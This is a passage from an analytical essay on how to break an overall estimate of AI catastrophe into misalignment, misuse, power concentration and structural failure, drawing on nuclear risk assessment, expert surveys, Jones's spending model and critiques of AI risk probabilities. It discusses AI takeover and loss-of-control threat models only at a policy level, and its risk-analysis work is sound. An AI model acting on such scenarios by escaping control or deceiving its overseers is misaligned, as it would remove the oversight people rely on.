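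Ann and Ben, who each put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, can show how much this matters. Ann gives 14 points to misalignment and 2 to each of the other causes. Ben gives 10 to power concentration, 2 to misalignment and 4 to each of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful halt would multiply misalignment by 0.2 and both misuse and structural failure by 0.4, and let *m* be its unknown multiplier for power concentration:

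- Ann's remaining risk: 2.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 2*m* = 4.4 + 2*m*
- Ben's remaining risk: 0.4 + 1.6 + 1.6 + 10*m* = 3.6 + 10*m*

If a halt leaves the risk of power concentration unchanged (*m* = 1), Ann's total risk falls to 6.4% and Ben's to 13.6%, so both should support it on risk alone. The halt stays safer than the present course for Ann until *m* reaches 7.8, but for Ben only until it reaches about 1.6. If the critics are right and enforcement doubles the risk of power concentration (*m* = 2), Ben's total rises to 23.6%, more than under the present course, so how his total divides between the risks matters again.

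### Many measures that make nothing worse

MacAskill thinks the risk of AI takeover is between 1 and 40%. He recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of pushing on many measures at once, including technical research, regulation and ways to slow AI development at the critical time. In his view, each helps a bit and many are easy. He adds that these measures ideally shouldn't aggravate other dangers, particularly human coups. For example, it would be a bad trade to centralise AI development so heavily that people become more likely to seize power with it.

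That condition makes his advice fairly independent of the split, because a package that lowers some components and raises none is safer for both Ann and Ben.

One reader replied that the "easier wins" aren't wins, because they wouldn't bring the risk of takeover below 50%, let alone to a comfortable 0.1%. The disagreement is largely about how much each measure reduces the risk. Suppose there are twenty measures and each removes 5% of whatever takeover risk is left. Together they would leave 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the original risk, so a 20% estimate would fall to about 7%. If each removes only 1%, they would leave 82%, and the estimate would fall only to about 16%. A 90% estimate would fall to about 32% in the first case and 74% in the second. The reader's pessimism makes sense if the measures are as weak as in the second case, or if they stop working once a system is much more capable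 than people.

MacAskill says someone could logically believe that the chance of ruin is 10% and that only a global moratorium could lower it, but he doesn't know anyone who believes both. Scher and colleagues come close. They think the danger is much greater than 10%, but argue that 10% would be enough to justify a halt and that a halt is the only acceptable protection against misaligned superintelligence. MacAskill, whose own estimates go up to 40%, favours many smaller measures because he isn't convinced that they would fail.

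### Causes that rise and fall together

Smoking contributes to both heart disease and lung cancer. A smoker doesn't need to know which is more likely to kill him before deciding to quit. The same might be true of the causes of AI catastrophe if they depend on shared conditions.

Barnett and Scher list several such conditions. Racing gives developers less time to notice signs of danger. The spread of powerful AI helps terrorists and also makes loss of control more likely, because more groups can then develop advanced AI and it becomes harder to get them all to stop. International cooperation reduces racing and makes it easier to share the benefits of AI. If competent governments and a slower pace would reduce all four components by similar proportions, someone's total would be a reasonable guide to how much they should value either.

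But a measure that improves one shared condition can worsen another. In MIRI's ratings, a US national project keeps powerful AI away from terrorists but speeds up the race, so the risk of misuse is low while the other three risks are high. Threats of sabotage slow AI development and also keep the risk of misuse low, but they make war more likely. Risks that are strongly linked now can therefore change in different directions when a government acts.

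Researchers could look for evidence in three places:

- **Differences between people.** They could ask many experts for their four components. If people with the same total nearly always divided it in similar proportions, the total would tell a listener most of what the split would.
- **Changes over time.** They could ask the same people again after an event such as the Hugging Face break-in. If the components usually rose and fell by similar proportions, that would suggest common drivers.
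- **Effects of policies.** They could ask for each component under a pause, under a national project and under the present course. If each policy changed a person's four components by about the same factor, the split would matter little to the choice.

Answers to the last question would be the most useful. A pessimistic person may give high figures for every component, which would make the components look linked even if they had no common cause. Comparing the same person's answers under different policies removes much of that effect. The expert study that rated 24 AI risks did something similar for one set of pragmatic measures. It found multipliers between about 0.4 and 0.6, which are similar enough to give this defence some support. But the set was a mixture of measures, and few governments will be choosing between a good mixture and no measures at all.

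### When p(doom) means AI takeover

Some people who give a p(doom) mean only the chance that misaligned AI takes over. Their total has just one component, so there is nothing to split. A LessWrong commenter defended "What's your P(AI takeover)?" as a reasonable question and added that it would be crazy to talk about takeover risk without ever giving an overall estimate. The same commenter disliked p(doom) because it is unclear which outcome it refers to.

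Asking about takeover clears up that ambiguity and is the right way to find out how worried an alignment researcher is, but it is less useful for choosing a policy. Even the commenter thought it was more important to discuss when powerful AI will arrive, because that bears more directly on decisions.

People who fear takeover also disagree about how it would happen. Asterisk's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even mildly different takeover stories suggest quite different research and policy agendas. If AI abilities jump suddenly, stopping development looks safest, whereas smooth improvement makes monitoring and alignment research more valuable.

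MacAskill's view of how fast AI should be developed shows how little an estimate of takeover risk settles. He says he is fairly agnostic about whether speeding up AI now is good or bad and keeps changing his mind, but he leaned towards mildly good when he wrote the comment. He expects a period when AI automates its own development, and he wants that period to be slow. He thinks that if it began earlier, a shortage of computing power would slow it more and society would recognise the danger sooner. Scher and colleagues would stop AI development over a 10% risk. MacAskill thinks the risk might be four times that and is unsure whether to slow down yet, although he wants the option to slow down later.

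### How much to spend

The total probability of catastrophe might settle how much to spend on safety overall, even if it can't settle which policies to choose. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones also compares AI with COVID-19, a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk and that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to deal with, although he says there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

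In his model, people decide what share *s* of their income to spend on reducing a risk of extinction that they will face once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. The best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, divided by one year's consumption. For the average American, it is about 180. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so the best share is about 1.8% of GDP.

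A headline probability supplies only one of the three numbers on the right. Jones's fuller version shows how much the others matter. In his baseline case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, spending can remove at most half of it, and one whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Spending anything is worthwhile only if, roughly,

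(share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate) × (number of years) × (value of removing all of the removable risk, in years of GDP) > 1

In the baseline case, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Case | Risk with no spending | Product | Best spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | 3 | 15.8% of GDP |
| Half the risk | 0.5% | 1.5 | 8.3% of GDP |
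| A tenth of the risk | 0.1% | 0.3 | Nothing |
| Spending one-fifth as effective | 1% | 0.6 | Nothing |

The third case supports the view that a very low total settles the matter. The last case shows that the same 1% can justify either a very large budget or none. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, it was still zero in about one run in eight.

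The risk in his formula also differs from most people's p(doom), because it assumes that nobody tries to reduce it.

How well spending works also depends on how the risk is split between causes. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones describes two worst cases, one in which someone uses AI to make a virus that could kill everyone, and one in which a superintelligent AI wipes people out, perhaps without malice. Suppose vaccines and air filters work well against the virus, but nobody has yet found a way to make superintelligence safe. Then someone whose 1% is mostly the virus should want a large budget, while someone with the same beliefs about what works, whose 1% is mostly superintelligence, might want a much smaller one. Spending is also only one kind of response, and a treaty that costs the treasury very little could cost the economy far more in lost growth.

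Jones's main conclusion holds up across many of his assumptions. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of his runs, even when he placed no value on future generations. Someone who knows only that the risk is around 1% therefore has a fair argument for spending much more than governments do now, but can't yet say how much or on what.

### What a full split leaves open

Two people can agree on every component and multiplier in the formula for remaining risk and still want opposite policies.

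People may disagree about how much a halt would sacrifice. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end America's lead. Jones had earlier asked how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth, and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of that work, shows that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer soon will therefore think a halt sacrifices much more than someone who expects ordinary research to find a cure a little later.

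People who agree on the costs can still disagree about how many future lives to count, from none to trillions. Jones's baseline of 15.8% of GDP counts only people alive today. When he adds a future population no larger than the present one, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American, the best share rises to 29.5%.

Finally, people differ in how they handle uncertainty. Suppose Ben's twin has the same components as Ben, and both think a halt is equally likely to multiply power concentration by 0.5 or by 2.5. Their remaining risk would be either 8.6% or 28.6%, which averages 18.6%. Ben supports the halt because that average is below 20%. His twin opposes it because he refuses any policy with an even chance of making the world much more dangerous. Because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous system, Scher and colleagues would set the limits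 low and prepare for a halt that lasts for decades.

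## How to split an estimate and how far to trust the parts

The example gave Ann and Ben their components. Anyone else has to estimate them for an event that has never happened. Nuclear engineers have worked on a milder version of this problem since the 1970s, and they use the total estimate for one purpose and its components for another.

### The total and the parts in a nuclear plant

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them, so they calculate it with a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a break in a pipe that cools the reactor core, and estimate how often each one happens. They then work out which combinations of further failures would lead from each event to core damage. The frequencies of these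 accident sequences add up to the core damage frequency, which is the closest thing a plant has to a headline probability.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes two levels of analysis beyond damage to the core, one for the release of radioactive material and one for harm to people and the environment outside the plant. A core can melt while the containment building stays intact, so one figure could not represent all three outcomes.

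Engineers use the total to judge whether a change to the plant is safe enough. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), told the NRC that the best way to compare options is to calculate what each would do to figures such as core damage frequency. It accepted that this is sometimes too hard, for example when a plant has to decide which of its many parts need special treatment. Engineers then rank the parts with importance measures. The two most common are:

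Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R₀) / R

Risk achievement worth = R₁ / R

R is the present core damage frequency, R₀ is the frequency if the part never failed, and R₁ is the frequency if the part were certain to fail. Fussell-Vesely importance is therefore the share of the risk that making the part perfectly reliable would remove, and risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the part were certain to fail.

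Suppose a nuclear plant has two safety systems. An emergency pump has to work if a pipe breaks, and backup generators have to work if the plant loses outside power. If either system fails when needed, the core is damaged.

| | Needed | Chance of failure | Core damage per 100,000 years | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency pump | Once in 1,000 years | 8% | 8 | 0.8 | 10 |
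| Backup generators | Once in 10 years | 0.02% | 2 | 0.2 | 1,001 |

The total is 10 per 100,000 years. An engineer with money for one improvement should spend it on the pump, because halving its failure rate would cut the total by 40%, while halving the generators' failure rate would cut it by 10%. But a manager deciding what the staff may switch off for repairs should worry most about the generators, since a plant without them would damage its core about once in ten years. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined a similar pair of measures for the NRC, one for choosing what to improve and one for choosing what to keep reliable.

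The advisory committee warned against relying too much on these scores. Each score describes one part, but several individually unimportant parts can matter a great deal together. The scores are also only as reliable as the assessment behind them, which may leave out fires or human error. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Some plants call a part highly important if its Fussell-Vesely score exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2, while others use different numbers. The Union of Concerned Scientists also warns against counting an accident twice. A loss of outside power also cuts off the reactor's normal water supply, so an analyst who adds up the two events separately will overstate the risk.

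A cause's share of someone's p(doom) works like its Fussell-Vesely importance, the fraction of a system's total risk that involves a given failure. Misalignment makes up 14 of Ann's 20 percentage points, so its importance is 0.7, and solving alignment could remove at most 70% of the risk she estimates.

People who publish a split almost never give anything like risk achievement worth, though, and a component may be small only because some safeguard is working. Suppose Ann gives power concentration just 2 points because armies still depend on soldiers who can refuse orders, and would give it 12 if they didn't. Without those soldiers her total would rise from 20 to 30, so their risk achievement worth is 1.5. She should strongly oppose a plan to automate the army, even though power concentration accounts for only a tenth of her total. Christiano's estimates imply a risk achievement worth of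 more than 3 for the effort people put into safety, because he thought human-built systems would be more than three times as likely to take over without it.

### Applying the method to AI

Analysts can do this for a reactor because they know most of the ways it can fail and how often its parts break. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts examined the problems that arise without that knowledge. No list of possible failures is complete for AI systems, because they do many kinds of work in unpredictable settings and nobody can fully determine how they reach decisions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares modelling AI risk to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

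The most detailed attempt so far covers cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They broke each one into four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step once the attacker has completed the one before. The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using case studies and reports on real attackers. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two tests of hacking ability. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Language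 models acting as experts gave estimates for all nine scenarios.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two they lowered it, which Murray and colleagues suspect was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The human experts expected a much larger rise than the simulated ones, in some comparisons more than ten times as large, though one human expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without it.

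Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts could see precisely where they disagree, which a headline figure doesn't show. If two experts expect the same damage, but one thinks AI will create more attackers and the other thinks it will make each attack more likely to succeed, they have reason to want different defences. The models estimate damage in dollars a year, not the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.

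Wisakanto and colleagues give up precision to cover more possible sources of harm. In their method, assessors work through a broad list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and connections to the world, and trace how each could lead to harm. They estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as an order of magnitude, and write down their assumptions. A report card then combines the results. Wisakanto and colleagues defend the loss of precision as preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

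### Splits that people have published

Most surveys of AI researchers ask only how likely a catastrophe is. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained in *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" that the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

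An earlier survey did ask about mechanisms. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 which scenarios they thought most likely, and 75 replied. The respondents disagreed widely. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett urged caution about the results, partly because the scenarios overlapped, so the answers can't be added up to a total. They also chose their respondents from organisations that work on AI risk, and the survey predates ChatGPT. Still, little has replaced it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that there was still no data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

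Individuals sometimes publish a split of their own. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. He gets there by multiplying five steps, each conditional on the ones before:

- People build superintelligent agents: 90%.
- Ordinary training fails to align them: 30%.
- Better alignment methods fail too: 30%.
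- No near miss persuades people to shut the project down: 40%.
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone: 80%.

Adelstein separately puts the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through people using it for that purpose, at perhaps 8%. He uses "p(doom)" only for the 2.6%. Someone who uses the term for all causes would put his p(doom) at nearly 11%, about four times as high, while agreeing with all his estimates.

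On these figures, solving alignment could remove only about a quarter of his total. Yet his main advice to readers is to get jobs in alignment if they can. That advice makes sense if he thinks alignment is much easier to make progress on than the other causes, but then it depends on how much easier, which he doesn't estimate.

### AI and the risk of a pandemic

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* estimates one component of the risk and how it would change with policy. For this study, the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Participants answered the question again for several possible AI abilities and safeguards.

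In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. With those abilities and strong safeguards, including compulsory screening of DNA orders and protections that stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, it was about 0.4%.

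The AI abilities multiply this risk by 5, and the safeguards multiply the result by about 0.27. The formula for remaining risk uses both multipliers, and a headline figure contains neither. The study still doesn't give the misuse component of anyone's headline figure, because its estimates are for a single year and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is very far from extinction. The multipliers also came from experts imagining safeguards, not from observing them in use.

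Some of these beliefs were later tested against evidence. The institute also asked people to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices little or no clear advantage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together once they had also seen one another's forecasts. They thought an outbreak would be only about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. An increase in the chance of success at one step therefore raises the probability of the whole component by a smaller factor, because attackers also need a motive, materials and luck.

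### The case against using these probabilities at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Another method is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers estimate the risk of a civilisation-ending asteroid this way, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Without either method, forecasters must ask people to trust their judgement, and forecasters' judgements vary enormously. In the Forecasting Research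 Institute's tournament, the estimates of an AI expert near the top of the expert range and a superforecaster near the bottom of the superforecaster range differed by at least a factor of 100.

A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster estimates very small risks well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%. The second forecaster badly exaggerates every very small risk, but these are a small share of the forecasts and barely affect the overall score. Telling from their scores who is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

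They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Policymakers then interpret the numbers however they like. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

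Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such figures. They want policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They add that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader reasonably asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their claim depends on a view about which components of the risk a restriction would raise, even though it doesn't require a total, and their case against unreliable estimates applies to that view as well.

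*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities at least make forecasters accountable, because people can check who has predicted AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress but object to forecasts of extinction. Their objection applies less to the misuse component, which includes steps that researchers can test in a laboratory, than to a coup by an AI company's chief executive, which nobody can test.

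*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. The evidence gives you 1/6 confidence that a star will come up, because one side definitely has one. A star is 4/6 plausible, because only two sides definitely lack one. If you had to name a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but that number wouldn't show that half the die is unseen.

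Lohn therefore suggests three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Suppose someone gives 4% to misuse and 4% to power concentration:

| | Will happen | Won't happen | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Power concentration | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.975 | 4% |

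The equal percentages don't show that this person knows a good deal about misuse and almost nothing about power concentration. Research on power concentration is more likely to change their mind than research on misuse, so a careful government might fund it before committing to any policy that depends on the 4%.

Lohn admits that experts may be no better at stating their ignorance than at stating probabilities. His method's results can also vary greatly with how much ignorance they state. If two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe and call the rest ignorance, their combined confidence in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, it is about 4%. This difference is also his strongest argument for asking experts how much they don't know, since a listener who hears only "15%" can't tell which kind of expert is speaking.

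### Why the parts can add up to too much

Splitting an estimate can change it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people usually judge an event to be more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. For example, people's separate estimates of the chances of dying from heart disease, from cancer and from other natural causes added up to more than other people's single estimate for "natural causes". Naming a cause brings to mind evidence that the general label does not. Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey, the question that mentioned loss of control got a higher median than the broader one.

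Someone who says 20% overall might give 12%, 6%, 5% and 6% when asked about the four components separately, which adds up to 29%. Neither total is obviously right. The separate questions may have reminded them of real dangers, or may just have made each danger more vivid. If the questions inflated every component by the same proportion, the person could multiply each by 20/29, and the ranking of policies by risk would not change.

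Describing some causes in more detail than others can skew the split. An alignment researcher who lists six ways for a system to escape control but writes only "coups" for power concentration will probably overestimate the risk from misalignment relative to power concentration. Rescaling the parts to fit the total won't correct this, so forecasters should describe each cause in about the same detail.

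Breaking one scenario into steps can push the estimate down. The probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, so setting each one slightly too low makes the total far too low. If Adelstein added ten percentage points to each of his five steps, his 2.6% would become 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 7.2%. Carlsmith's original 5% also came from a chain of steps, as did the 1.6% that Bates calculated for out-of-control AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates warns that an average can mislead when the probabilities of the steps are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

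### When a ranking survives bad numbers

Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on how policies rank may matter more than accuracy. Two models could give very different figures for the expected damage and still rank two measures in the same order. Participants in their workshop thought that many current methods underestimate the total risk because they cover only some of the ways things can go wrong. Such a method can help people choose among safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough.

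Only some kinds of error change a ranking. If all of Ann's components are too high by the same factor, she is in Cara's position. The supervised project is still safer than the open developers, but it may not be worth its drawbacks.

Her ranking can also withstand a large error in a single component. By the inequality that decides between the two policies, she should switch only if power concentration were nearly 8 points instead of 2, or misalignment were below 2 points instead of 14. Smaller errors can reverse the ranking if they go in opposite directions. If she has put misalignment three times too high and power concentration three times too low, the open developers are safer. Forecasters disagree about the total by a factor of 100, so they could easily be wrong about two components by a factor of three each.

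The ranking is most fragile if Ann is wrong about whether a policy raises or lowers her largest component. Dora agreed with Ann's whole split but chose the opposite policy because she thought secrecy would make misalignment worse. More precise estimates of the components wouldn't have settled their disagreement. A policy that lowers some components and raises none avoids this problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to look for measures that work across many estimates is sound here.

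### Regulators and companies already work by domain

Few official rules mention a headline probability. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and developers have since published frameworks that name specific dangerous abilities and what the company will do if a model reaches them. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks under its framework. Anthropic judged in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Each finding calls for its own precautions, and combining the findings into one score would hide which precautions a company needs.

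The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models also separates the risks. Developers must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code requires developers to estimate and model these risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define those methods. California's SB 53 uses a single definition of catastrophe, covering events with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

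These thresholds mostly measure what a model can do, which isn't the same as a component of risk. Murray and colleagues point out that a company measuring only abilities can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the danger. The EU's four risks also leave gaps, since they correspond mainly to misuse and misalignment. A company could pass every test on the list while its chief executive gave the model a secret loyalty, or while competition pushed the whole industry to move too fast.

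### What to ask someone who quotes a figure

A listener can get much more out of a headline figure with a few further questions.

1. Which outcome do you mean, and by when?
2. What do you expect governments and companies to do about it? If the figure already assumes a lot of safety work, it isn't a reason to cut that work.
3. How does it divide among misalignment, misuse, power concentration and structural failure? Ask for the total before the parts. If the parts add up to much more, the gap gives some idea of how unsettled the estimate is.
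4. How strong is the evidence for each part, and how strong is the evidence against it? Lohn recommends that policymakers ask both whenever they ask for a probability.
5. Which safeguards keep the small parts small? This is the question that risk achievement worth answers for a reactor.
6. What decision is the figure for? A reader of Gary Marcus's newsletter, who is writing a PhD on the subject, suggests starting here, because the probability matters only if it could change what somebody does.
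7. What would your preferred policy do to each part, including any it might make worse?
8. What would make you change sides? Ann could answer that one precisely: evidence that power concentration deserves 8 points instead of 2.
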